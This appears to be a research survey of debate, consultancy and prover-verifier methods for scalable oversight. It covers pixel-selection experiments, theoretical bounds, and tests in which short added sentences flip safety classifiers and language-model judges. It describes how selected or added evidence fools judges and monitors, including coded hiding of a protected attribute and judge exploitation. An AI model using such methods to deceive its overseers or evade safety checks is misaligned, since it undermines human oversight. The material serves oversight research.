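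The game has two measures of success. Selection accuracy is the share of images on which the agent commits to the true class. Judge accuracy is the share on which the judge ranks the true class highest. They can differ because an agent may commit to "7" while the opponent's cells persuade the judge that the digit is a 1. Selection accuracy matters more when the judge is used only to train the agent, since users will later get the agent's answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) also argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight protocol.

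The table shows results for a frozen judge trained on random masks. The first three columns of figures give classifier accuracy and the last three give selection accuracy, all in per cent. Consultancy and debate use full-strength players, which search every possibility.

| Image set | Full image | 4 random cells | 4 best cells | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Debate, 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
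| MNIST | 99.2 | 60.6 | 99.2 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7 | 58.0 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5 | 66.7 | 90.5 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0 | 55.6 | 96.8 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 39.3 | 70.2 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6 | 31.0 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

To choose the "4 best cells", an oracle finds the mask that makes the judge most confident in the class the full-image classifier predicts. With these cells, the judge's accuracy is within 0.2 points of the full-image classifier's on the four MNIST and FashionMNIST sets, and within 2.3 points on the others. The researchers interpret the accuracy gap between random and best cells as how much good selection could improve the judge's accuracy.

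On CIFAR-10, the full-image classifier names the wrong class for 29% of images, and on those images the oracle steers the judge towards the wrong class. If the judge had resisted, it should have been right on some of them, which could have raised its accuracy above 70.9%. Its accuracy was no higher than that, so four true cells can apparently lead this judge to a wrong class about as well as to the right one, at least when the wrong class is a plausible mistake.

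### A consultant that searches harder

The full-strength consultant searches every pair of class and mask for the one that gives the judge the highest confidence, then commits to it. Letting the consultant choose its own answer makes the comparison with debate fairer, since Elasky and colleagues point out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

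The consultant's reward doesn't depend on the truth, and a thorough search can lead it to choose a wrong label. Suppose the image shows a 4. Averaged over all masks, the judge gives 60% to "4" and 15% to "9". The best mask for "4" raises the judge's confidence to 99.7%, but an odd combination of cells raises "9" to 99.9%. The consultant then commits to "9", even if 58,904 other masks favour "4".

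To vary how hard the consultant searches, the researchers used quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a way of limiting optimization. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-ranked options instead of always taking the best one. Here the consultant works as follows:

1. For each class, it ranks all 58,905 masks by the judge's confidence in that class.
2. It averages this confidence over the top n masks and commits to the class with the highest average.
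3. It shows the judge one of the top n masks for that class, picked at random.

With n = 1, this is the full-strength consultant. With n = 58,905, the masks are completely random, and the consultant commits to the class that the judge favours on average over all masks. Intermediate values limit the damage from rare masks. With n = 589, for example, no mask is more than about 100 times as likely to appear as it would be under random selection. (The class itself is always the best-scoring one, because a random class would usually be wrong.)

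The consultant's answer is true less often when it searches more thoroughly. Its selection accuracy falls on all six image sets between random masks and full strength, by 3.1 points on MNIST, 6.8 on FashionMNIST and 8.2 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy falls further on the whitened versions, by 22.8, 21.9 and 12.8 points respectively. The decline is almost steady, and no intermediate setting is more than 0.17 points better than random masks. On whitened FashionMNIST, the full-strength consultant is right 50.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge alone with four random cells.

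On five of the six sets, judge accuracy first rises as the consultant searches harder and finds more informative cells, then falls as the search reaches masks that exploit the judge. On whitened FashionMNIST, it peaks at 63.2% before dropping to 50.6%. On the sixth set, ordinary MNIST, it rises throughout. A tester who stopped at moderate optimization would conclude that letting the consultant pick the evidence helps the judge.

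These results only partly support premise 1a, because the consultant is rewarded for the judge's confidence and its false answers are a side effect. The oracle result suggests that an adversary that picked all four cells to get a particular wrong verdict would probably do more damage. The side effect still matters for AI oversight, because an agent trained to please a judge has the same incentive as this consultant.

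### What an opponent adds

In debate, the first player commits to a class and picks two of the four cells, and an opponent picks the other two. In the frozen-judge experiments, the opponent only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first player's class, without naming a class of its own. The players either take one turn each, picking two cells at once, or alternate single cells over four turns.

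Both players use exact minimax, meaning that each move is the best one against the best possible reply. In the two-turn version, the first player chooses from 630 pairs of cells, and the opponent then chooses from 561 replies. For each class and each pair, the program finds the reply that leaves the judge least confident in that class. A class's value is the judge's confidence in it after the best pair and the reply to that pair, and the first player commits to the class with the highest value.

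One odd mask is no longer enough to make the judge accept a false class. In the example above, making a 4 look like a 9 may take four particular cells. The first player chooses only two cells, and the opponent can use the other two choices to show something that a 9 would not contain.

At full strength, debate has higher selection accuracy than consultancy on all six image sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But it stays close to the average over all masks, ranging from 4.0 points below it to 1.8 points above. Even at the best quantilizer setting, with both players choosing among the same number of options, debate exceeds that average by at most 2.87 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets.

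Debate has no clear advantage in judge accuracy either. With each protocol at its best setting, the judge is more accurate under consultancy on four of the six sets. This is partly because, in debate, an opponent picks half of the cells to undermine a class that is usually true. A stronger opponent makes the first player's class slightly more likely to be true, but also makes the cells harder for the judge to read.

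The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly keeps the first player away from the rare masks that fool the judge, which choosing masks at random also does. If debate also helped the judge combine evidence in a new way, one would expect accuracy to rise clearly above the random-mask average, towards that of the full-image classifier. On whitened FashionMNIST, the full-image classifier scores 24.5 points above the random-mask average, and debate gains at most 2.87 of those points.

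In the 2018 results, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, but averaging over many random views might have achieved much of the same gain. On MNIST with four cells, averaging alone raises accuracy from 60.6% to 93.5%. The two games are too different to compare directly, because a cell contains more than one pixel and the 2018 debaters could not reveal black pixels.

An opponent does not always stop a debater from exploiting the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that debaters can also learn to exploit the judge in training with language models.

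### Judges that learn from selected evidence

A frozen judge treats the four cells as a random sample, even when another system has selected them, so the researchers also trained judges inside the game. At each step, the players make their best moves against the current judge, and the judge then takes one gradient step towards the image's true label.

Searching every mask at every step would take too long, so each protocol tries 1,296 combinations of cells per image. The consultant tries 1,296 random masks. In a two-turn debate, the first player tries 36 pairs of cells and the opponent tries 36 replies to each. In a four-turn debate, the players try six cells at each turn.

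The researchers compared three rules for the opponent. A critic only attacks the first player's class. An early rival must also commit to a class right after the first player does, and it scores by making the judge prefer its own class. A late rival names its class only once all four cells are visible. Each debate has a shuffled control, in which a separate judge sees cells selected in the same way but doesn't know which player revealed them.

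The table shows results in per cent for consultancy and two-turn debates. In the first two columns of figures, the judge sees only the cells. In the last two, it also sees the class or classes that the players have committed to.

| Protocol | MNIST, claim hidden: judge accuracy | MNIST, claim hidden: selection accuracy | MNIST, claim shown: selection accuracy | Whitened FashionMNIST, claim shown: selection accuracy |
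|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Debate, critic | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 75.4 |
| Shuffled control | 87.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 75.9 |
| Debate, early rival | 58.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 76.2 |
| Shuffled control | 57.9 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 74.3 |
| Debate, late rival | 87.8 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 75.5 |
| Shuffled control | 86.8 | 92.1 | 93.8 | 75.3 |

Consultancy benefits most from the training. Its selection accuracy is 95.8% on MNIST, compared with 90.4% against the frozen judge, and 75.5% on whitened FashionMNIST, compared with 50.6%. Part of the improvement may come from the weaker search, since 1,296 masks are only 2.2% of the total. But a stronger search now seems to raise accuracy rather than lower it. In a further run on whitened FashionMNIST, judges trained with 324 masks per image reached 73.6%, and those trained with 1,296 reached 76.6%. A judge trained on the consultant's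 selections can learn from how they were chosen, so a better search gives it better evidence.

Debate no longer has a clear advantage. Its largest lead over consultancy in the table is 0.8 points, for the early rival on whitened FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, with 144 combinations for each protocol, two-turn debate was about one point ahead, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant. Four-turn debates almost always did worse than two-turn debates. The researchers found no clear explanation, but the small number of candidates per turn may be the cause, because the two lengths did about equally well with exact search against the frozen judge.

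Judges that don't see the claims do better when they know which player revealed each cell. In the critic debates on MNIST, their accuracy rises from 87.0% to 92.3% with two turns and from 73.7% to 85.2% with four. They may be using the adversarial structure of debate, or they may only be working out from the first player's cells which class that player has committed to. The difference mostly disappears when the judge sees the claims, which fits the second, simpler explanation, though those judges also had a different network architecture, so the comparison isn't exact. For selection accuracy, the controls are often as good as the debates or better.

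Naming the rival early causes a problem with the scoring rule when the first player names a class that no rival could beat. The opponent's best option is then to name the same class, which makes the two scores cancel regardless of what the judge sees, so neither player has a reason to reveal informative cells. The players' answers are mostly correct, but the judge's accuracy drops to 58.4%, roughly what it gets from random cells. Naming the rival late avoids this because the cells are already visible before the opponent can cancel the score.

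A judge that sees the claims learns to adopt them, and its accuracy is within a fraction of a point of the selection accuracy. It can still shape an agent during training, because the agent loses reward on lies that the visible cells expose, which keeps most of its claims true. But the judge is poor at detecting the false claims that remain and nearly always accepts them.

The researchers also trained judges to output a single probability that the first player's claim was correct, but this design failed. Ten of the 13 judges ended with a selection accuracy of about 10%, which is chance, and the best reached 20.4%, even though the judges' training loss fell steadily. Presumably a judge that has learned to predict "false" with confidence can be right without giving the agent a useful signal about which answer is true.

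Irving and colleagues avoided training the judge together with the debaters because doing so requires knowing the truth during the game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows it. The study that used the 36-cell game had a different aim. The theoretical case for debate assumes a judge with limited computing power but no errors to exploit, and a frozen judge doesn't satisfy that assumption. The study's trained judges show what a small network can achieve when it has a label for every training image. Developers who lack such labels can't assume that their own judges will improve in the same way.

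### More pixels, and more true pixels

Four cells are very little evidence, so a judge might be harder to mislead if it saw somewhat more. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) tested this on MNIST in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*. In their protocol, an agent sees the image and reveals a set of pixels. It gets more reward for revealing fewer pixels, but loses reward if the next agent can change the judge's verdict by adding true pixels.

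The researchers also prepared the judge for adversarial selection by training it on random masks, half of them biased towards pixels with ink. For each image, they added a few true pixels chosen to lower the judge's confidence in the right digit. After training, the agents revealed 34.9 of the 784 pixels on average, and the judge named the right digit 98.6% of the time. The test used only 50 images for each of four training runs.

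Hudson and colleagues then tested whether adding more true pixels could change the verdict. They added up to 32, one at a time, always choosing the pixel that changed the judge's output most. Of the selections, 40.7% were stable. For the rest, the added pixels shifted at least a quarter of the judge's probability to other digits, or the judge's original verdict already differed that much from its verdict on the full image. Such a shift doesn't always change the top digit, so the share of wrong answers would be lower than 59.3%. But a judge can be right on almost all the selections it normally receives and still be sensitive to an adversary that adds true evidence.

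Hudson and colleagues made the selections more stable by trying more possible replies to each one during training, penalizing the agent for the worst of them, and counting much smaller shifts in the verdict as changes. The share of stable selections rose to 90.6%, but the average selection grew from 31.4 to 71.5 pixels.

The judge's training also mattered. When the judge in a 14-by-14-pixel version was trained without adversarial pixels, the share of selections that survived a search for verdict-changing additions fell from 77.5% to 33.5%, even though the agents revealed more pixels (22.6 instead of 15.1). This supports the finding from the 36-cell game that a judge's weakness to chosen evidence depends heavily on the evidence it was trained on.

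### Where random evidence stops helping

The judges in these experiments are tiny. The frozen judge in the 36-cell game has two convolutional layers and one hidden layer, and it can't reason about why a player chose a cell. A larger model might make better use of a debate's structure. The researchers tried a very simple form of argument by letting the players attach one bit to each cell, which the judge could learn to interpret. The players used the bits mostly to repeat the first player's claim, which the judge already had as input, and accuracy barely changed.

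The images themselves may matter even more. Random cells of an image are informative, so the average over all masks usually favours the true class. An opponent can therefore do well just by keeping the first player's selection close to random.

Other kinds of evidence don't work this way. Suppose the answer to a question is on one line of a 10,000-line book, and the judge sees four random lines. Only one view in 2,500 contains the answer. The judge has to guess in the rest, and if its guesses lean towards a wrong answer, the average over all views will be wrong too. Someone then has to select the evidence, and keeping that selection close to random would no longer protect the judge.

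## When chosen evidence can mislead a judge in theory

A judge that knows someone selected its evidence can allow for the selection. If an agent reports three passing tests and the judge knows the agent ran five, the judge has good reason to suspect that the other two failed. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when such suspicion protects a judge. They assume that all the evidence is true, so r is 0 in their models.

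### What silence tells a judge

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has data about a product. He can report or conceal any piece of it but can't misreport it. He earns more if the buyer buys more, and she buys more if she expects higher quality. Milgrom proved that in every sequential equilibrium, the salesman reveals everything relevant to her decision. A sequential equilibrium is roughly one where both sides act in their own interest after any possible report and the buyer's expectations are correct.

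For example, suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the seller can prove the quality or stay silent. If the buyer took silence to mean average quality, 2.5, sellers with a 3 or a 4 would prove it. Only the 1s and 2s would then stay silent, so the buyer would take silence to mean 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would prove it too. In the end, the buyer takes silence to mean 1. Economists call this unravelling.

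Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can always report everything, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full truth would. But a buyer with correct expectations can't overestimate quality on average, so the vaguer reports never raise her estimate above what the full truth would give.

This works only if the buyer knows a lot. Milgrom points out that she can, in effect, verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". A judge that doesn't know how many tests an agent ran won't notice that two are missing. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling breaks down when the receiver doesn't know what the sender knows. In the example above, suppose the seller knows the quality only half the time. The buyer can't tell an ignorant seller from one with bad news, so her estimate after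 silence is about 2.2. Sellers who know that the quality is 1 or 2 then profit from saying nothing.

The judge also has to know which answer a system is arguing for. Otherwise it can't tell what the omitted evidence is likely to show. It then has to draw the right conclusion from the omission, which the frozen judges in the pixel games never did.

Many weak judges don't meet these conditions. A monitor that reads a shortened log often can't distinguish what the agent left out from what the software cut to save space. If the monitor treats every gap as evidence against the agent, it will reject honest agents with long logs.

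Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the d observations. If the observations are independent given the quality, and higher values are always better evidence of quality, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that each hidden observation is no better than the worst one she sees.

A judge that knows the agent chose the evidence loses information but is not misled. Suppose a judge can read only three of an agent's five test results, and the agent picks which three. An agent whose tests all passed will show three passes, and so will an agent with two failures. If the judge drew the three results at random, the agent with two failures would show three passes only one time in ten. Three passes are good evidence against two failures if the judge drew the results at random, but no evidence if the agent picked them. A judge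 that treats the agent's picks as a random draw will trust the agent too much.

### A listener who can check two aspects

A judge with limited attention can do better by fixing in advance which evidence will persuade it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied this with a question that depends on five aspects. One example is a dispute over which of two television channels is better, where an expert has named the better channel for each weekday. The right answer is the channel the expert named for more days. All 32 possible weeks count equally.

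Two debaters know the whole week. Debater 1 always argues for channel A and debater 2 for channel B. Each may reveal only days that favour its own channel, and neither can lie. The week has five days and the listener hears at most two, so d is 5 and k is 2. A listener who always chose B would be wrong in 16 weeks. A listener who saw two random days, chose a channel if it won both, and tossed a coin after a split would be wrong in 10 on average.

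Glazer and Rubinstein compared three procedures. In the first, only debater 1 speaks and may reveal two days. In the second, each debater may reveal one day, and they do so at the same time. In the third, debater 2 may reply after hearing debater 1. The table lists the number of errors for the best rule in each procedure and for two simpler rules.

| Procedure | When the listener chooses A | Errors in 32 weeks |
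|---|---|---|
| One speaker | Debater 1 shows any two days | 10 |
| One speaker, best rule | Both days fall in Monday–Wednesday, or both in Thursday–Friday | 4 |
| Simultaneous debate, best rule | Debater 2's day is not next to debater 1's (Friday counts as next to Monday) | 5 |
| Sequential debate, best rule | Debater 2 can't answer with a day from a fixed list | 3 |
| Sequential debate, simple rule | Debater 2 can't answer with another day from the same group, Monday–Wednesday or Thursday–Friday | 7 |

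Under the first rule, the judge takes the evidence at face value, so debater 1 wins whenever A has at least two good days. This is the wrong result in the 10 weeks when A has exactly two. Under the second rule, debater 1 must show two good days from the same group. If A has three good days, at least two of them must fall in the same group, so debater 1 never loses a case it should win. It wins wrongly only when A has exactly two good days and both are in the same group, which happens in four weeks.

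In the simultaneous debate, each debater has to guess the other's choice. Under the best rule, the judge has an even chance of being right in each of ten weeks, so it makes five errors on average.

The best sequential rule lists the valid replies to each day. Debater 2 can answer Monday with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday or Friday, Wednesday with Thursday, Thursday with Tuesday or Friday, and Friday with Monday or Thursday. If debater 1 names Tuesday and debater 2 has no valid reply, A must have won on Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday. The listener learns about three days from at most two arguments, because the lack of a valid reply is also evidence. The rule fails for only three combinations of results: when A wins only on Monday and Tuesday, only on Wednesday and Thursday, or only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

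So an opponent helps only slightly, and only if the listener applies an odd rule. Under the simpler rule with two groups, debate produces seven errors, compared with four for a single speaker using the same groups. A weak judge that can't learn or follow the complicated rule may do better with one speaker.

Glazer and Rubinstein describe a different procedure, in which the listener checks at most one day and is never wrong. Debater 1 lists three days that it says A won, and debater 2 wins only by showing that B won one of them. Debater 1 can now make a false claim about days the listener hasn't seen, but debater 2 can always refute it by revealing one listed day that B won.

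### Feature debates

The listener above knows how the evidence reached it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* instead considers a judge that knows how likely every possible world is and updates its beliefs without error, except that it treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them.

A world is an endless list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them, such as the probability that a plan is safe. A feature debate then runs as follows:

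1. Both debaters see every feature, and each gives an answer from 0 to 1.
2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, always truthfully, until each has revealed k/2.
3. The judge works out the expected value of the quantity, given the k features it has seen.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to that value wins by the difference.

Short debates settle every question that depends on at most k/2 features, because an honest debater can reveal all of those features by itself. The judge then knows the answer whatever the opponent shows.

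One more relevant feature can make the debate fail. Suppose a plan is safe only if ten conditions all hold. Each has an even chance of holding, and in fact they all do. With k = 10, the honest debater reveals five of them while its opponent reveals irrelevant features. The judge then puts the probability that the plan is safe at 1 in 32. The opponent doesn't need any evidence against the plan, because the debate ends before the honest debater can reveal the other five conditions.

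Parity questions are even harder. If the question is whether the number of satisfied conditions is odd, the judge's estimate stays at one half until it has seen all ten features. Unless one debater can reveal all ten, both debaters do best by answering "one half", which is wrong in every world.

A dishonest debater can also use up its opponent's turns. It may reveal a rare problem that would make the plan unsafe, knowing that an equally rare fact solves the problem. The honest debater must then use a turn to present the solution. If the solution consists of several facts, answering one misleading argument takes several turns.

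Debate works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, so both debaters reveal their strongest pieces. Suppose four pieces of evidence for the truth multiply its odds by 8, 4, 4 and 2, and two pieces against it each halve them. Starting from even odds, the full evidence favours the truth by 64 to 1. In a debate with k = 4, the debaters reveal two features each, and the judge's odds are 8 to 1 for the truth. A dishonest consultant who picked all four features would show the two pieces against the truth and two irrelevant ones, which gives 4 to 1 for the wrong answer.

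But the debate misleads the judge if the case for the truth rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose 100 pieces each multiply the odds of the truth by 1.1, and the liar has two that each divide them by 4. All the evidence favours the truth by about 860 to 1, but a debate with k = 4 favours the lie by about 13 to 1. A judge that accounted for how the evidence was selected would treat it as only the strongest from each side, and allow that the rest might point the other way.

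The paper also derives that a debate's result is probably far from the truth if it changes much when the speakers switch order. The 2018 pixel debates fit this pattern, since moving second was a large advantage in the less accurate version and a small one in the more accurate version.

### What Merlin's features prove

In these models, the judge has access to the probability of every possible world. A trained network doesn't, so Wäldchen and colleagues looked for a guarantee based on errors that a tester can measure.

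High accuracy doesn't establish that the features a helpful selector picks are really evidence for the verdict. Suppose half of the images show boats, half show islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky. Merlin, the helpful selector, could always send a patch of sea for boats and a patch of sky for islands. Arthur, the judge, would learn this code and be right every time, although neither patch is evidence for either class. Morgana, the adversary, could then make Arthur mistake a boat for an island by sending sky from a boat image. To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" to both patches, so Merlin has to send something that really distinguishes boats from islands.

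Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative Merlin's features are by their average precision. If Merlin picks a feature from a random image and we draw another random image that contains the same feature, the average precision is the probability that the two images belong to the same class. With two equally common classes, it is 0.5 for useless features and 1 for perfect ones.

The bound depends on five quantities:

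- The completeness error c is the share of images on which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's feature.
- The soundness error s is the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class.
- The class imbalance B is how many times as common the larger class is as the smaller.
- The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana fools Arthur with how often Merlin convinces him. It covers only images that contain one of Merlin's convincing features.
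- The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures whether features that are spread over many images in one class are crowded into a few images in the other.

Both errors refer to whichever class has the higher one. With q = κ/α, the theorem for two classes is:

precision ≥ 1 − c − qs / (1 − c + qs/B)

If c and s are both 5%, the classes are balanced, and q is 1, then precision is at least 0.90, and Merlin's features carry at least 0.53 of a possible 1 bit of information about the class. If q is 10, the lower bound on precision falls to 0.61, not far above chance. If q is 100, the bound falls to 0.11, which is below chance and therefore uninformative.

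The proof begins with all the features that Merlin uses to convince Arthur that a boat image shows a boat. Because completeness is high, nearly every boat image contains at least one of them. Arthur would also answer "boat" if Morgana sent him one of these features from an island image. Because soundness is high, she can rarely do this, so few island images contain any of them. The bound includes α because, if Morgana overlooks some of those island images, their true share is larger than the measured share. Together, the features therefore separate boats from islands well.

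That doesn't make each feature informative. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 images. Class A has six images, each with a different fish, and one image with six fruits. Class B has six images with one fruit each and one image with all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever he can. This works on 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two, so both errors are 1/7. But every fish appears once in each class, so Arthur learns nothing about the class from seeing one.

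The precision is 0.5 despite the small errors because the fish are spread across six images in class A and crowded into one image in class B. Each fish is therefore in one sixth of the class A images that contain fish, and in all of the class B images that do. The ratio of these fractions is κ, which is 6 here. With κ = 6, the theorem correctly guarantees a precision of at least 0.36. If the tester had assumed κ = 1, the formula would have given a false lower bound of 0.71.

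κ is hard to calculate for real data. It can't exceed the number of features in one image, but for four cells out of 36 that still allows 58,905. With a value anywhere near that, the bound would be useless. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it computationally difficult to discover and use such unusual sets of features, but they leave the question open.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to debate, where Arthur sees features from both selectors together. In one of the paper's counterexamples, each input is a pair of numbers. The pair (3, 4) belongs to class A and shares its 3 with (3, 2) and its 4 with (5, 4), both in class B. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur picks the matching pair with the largest sum. Arthur correctly picks (3, 4) when he sees the 3, and Morgana only confirms his choice if she adds the 4. He is always right, even though neither number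 on its own favours a class. If Morgana could show him the 4 alone, he would pick (5, 4) and be wrong.

### From census records to concepts

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether soundness prevents a biased system from hiding its reasons. Using census records with 12 features, they trained Arthur to accept only men based on one feature per record, and penalized Merlin for revealing the person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin used a code, sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to revealing the person's sex. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, about chance.

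The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex, and Merlin could have used them to convey it. Measuring soundness reveals an arbitrary code, but it doesn't prevent Merlin from using a feature that really is correlated with the hidden one.

They checked the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. They estimated precision by searching the collection for other images with the same pixels. For one selection from a 4, they found 13 such images, all 4s. The bound, calculated as if κ and α were small, was always below the measured precision. It was close when Arthur saw many pixels. When he saw very few (small k), it dropped sharply, partly because he tended to give up on one of the two digits, so the guarantee is least helpful for the weakest judges.

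Selecting pixels is also difficult in large images, so *Neural Concept Verifier* has the players select concepts instead. A separate, frozen network first describes the image by the objects in it or by how well it matches each word in a long list. Merlin and Morgana then choose which entries in this description Arthur sees (32 for photographs). The table compares this method with a version that selects pixels, with results in per cent.

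| Image set | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (drawn objects, 3 classes) | 96.6 | 99.99 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (drawn objects, 7 classes) | 97.6 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 |
| COCOLogic (photographs with logical rules) | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 |

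Using concepts instead of pixels greatly improves completeness on photographs but barely changes soundness, which was already high. A judge that always answered "Don't know" would have perfect soundness, so the pixel version's 99.7% on ImageNet isn't impressive when its completeness is 35.1%. The concept version is more convincing because it answers most questions correctly and still resists Morgana.

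The comparison also reflects the quality of the network that supplies the concepts. Thirty-two words from a model trained on a vast number of captioned images contain far more information than 32 raw pixels. The concepts are true features of the image only if that network describes it correctly. An adversary that can alter the image may be able to change the network's description, and soundness against Morgana doesn't cover this attack.

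### How strong Morgana has to be

All these soundness figures depend on who plays Morgana. For the precision bound, she only has to find the features that Merlin uses, about as reliably as he does. Oversight requires more, because a later adversary may use features that Merlin never sends, such as the rare masks that fooled the frozen judge. Arthur would then be wrong, even though the bound would still hold because Merlin's features would be as informative as before. To be safe, a judge must be trained against a Morgana at least as strong as any later adversary, over every selection that adversary can make.

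When the input is small, a tester can try every selection. Choosing up to seven columns from a census table with 14 gives Morgana a few thousand combinations at most. This is impossible for large inputs, since there are about 4 × 10⁹² ways to choose 32 concepts from a list of 10,000. The Morgana in *Neural Concept Verifier* is a small network that proposes one selection per image. The paper states that its soundness figures describe robustness against the kind of adversary used in training, and it doesn't estimate α. Giving Merlin and Morgana the same architecture makes it plausible that they are equally strong, but doesn't show that a slower search would fail.

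One experiment on digit images by Wäldchen and colleagues comes closer to a test. Merlin was a trained network, while Morgana ran an optimizer on each test image. The bound was more pessimistic than with a network as Morgana, as one would expect when Morgana can adapt to an image and Merlin can't.

The pixel experiments suggest that the assumption often fails. The digit judge of Hudson, Sosis and Petrov and the network that Zhong, Huang and Liu trained on single-step attacks both had adversarial pixels in their training data, but stronger searches still changed many of their verdicts. A judge's high soundness against a quick Morgana is therefore weak evidence of its soundness against an adversary that can search for longer.

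### Optimal debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues give the most optimistic result about selected information. They model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alone, the judge can answer only questions in the class P. If one system proposes a solution for the judge to check, it can answer questions in NP. With two opposing debaters who play optimally over a polynomial number of turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

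The proof uses the standard fact that every problem in PSPACE can be restated as the question of whether the first player can win a certain game of polynomial length, where a simple algorithm can tell who won at the end. If both players play perfectly, one game settles the question, and the judge only has to check the final position.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 2²⁰, about a million:

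1. Alice also states how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Subtraction gives the number in the upper half.
2. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob picks again.
4. After 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

If Alice's total is false, at least one of her two half-counts must also be false. Bob can trace the false count down to a single number, where the judge will catch the error. The judge does some subtraction and tests one number out of a million, and the debaters alone choose which one.

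This is consistent with the failures of feature debates, because the debaters here can also make claims about things that the judge hasn't seen. The same method settles the parity question. Alice states whether the count is odd or even in each half of the list, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half. With 1,024 features, the judge has to see only one of them after ten rounds. The safe plan with ten conditions is easier still, because Bob has to name a condition that fails, and none does. The effect of a small k therefore depends heavily on whether the debaters may make claims that a single feature can refute.

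Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach PSPACE. The result depends on optimal play, so Bob must always find the false half. Real debaters may face arguments in which neither can find the error. The result also requires the revealed evidence to be true. If Alice could alter the last number before the judge saw it, she could defend any total.

If chosen evidence can mislead the judge, a different assumption fails, namely that the final check is always correct. Suppose the judge can correctly tell whether each of a million numbers is prime, except for one composite number that it accepts as prime. Alice adds one to the true total and, in every round, puts the extra prime in the half that contains this number. Bob correctly disputes that half each time, and after 20 rounds the judge checks the number and confirms that it is prime. The judge therefore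 accepts a false total even though Bob made no mistakes.

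## Language-model judges and small misleading inputs

In theory, a single systematic error in the judge can let the wrong side win an optimally played debate. Language-model judges make many errors, and several tests from 2026 measured how often a short text is enough to cause one.

### What counts as small

Text has no natural unit like the pixel, so the same addition may count as 20 tokens, one sentence, one cited fact or part of one document. Gao's judges read at most 512 tokens of a response, so 20 added tokens are about 4% of a full-length response, twice the share that 20 pixels make up in a CIFAR-10 image. If a fact-checker reads five documents and one is forged, r is 1 and d is 5, however long the forgery is. Failure rates for different judges are comparable only if they use the same unit.

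Small inputs can also mislead a judge in different ways:

- **Added wording** carries no evidence about the question. It counts as altered evidence.
- **True but irrelevant facts** are chosen evidence, so r is 0. The judge goes wrong by giving them too much weight.
- **A false answer defended by a stronger model** may be as long as the defender likes, so r may be the whole text.

### Added wording

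Gao started with 596 model responses that people had labelled harmful or harmless. Gao then added harmless wording in four ways to each harmful response that a judge had correctly flagged, without changing the harmful text. For a classifier trained to detect harm, at least one of the four additions changed the verdict in 3.4% of cases. For three small chat models with a grading prompt, the figure was between 57% and 100%. The highest figures come from few cases. The model with the 100% flip rate had recognized only 16 of the roughly 270 harmful responses.

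Dedicated classifiers seem to be safer than chat models on some tasks but not on others. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same attacks to eight judges. One false sentence about an email's purpose made Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged before. The five chat models missed between 0% and 28%.

The same study included Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When the task was to block harmful requests, adding one sentence led GPT-6 Astra to allow 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, while Jev allowed only 9% of those it had blocked. Li and colleagues point out that the sentence also narrowed what the message asked for, so some of the new verdicts may be correct.

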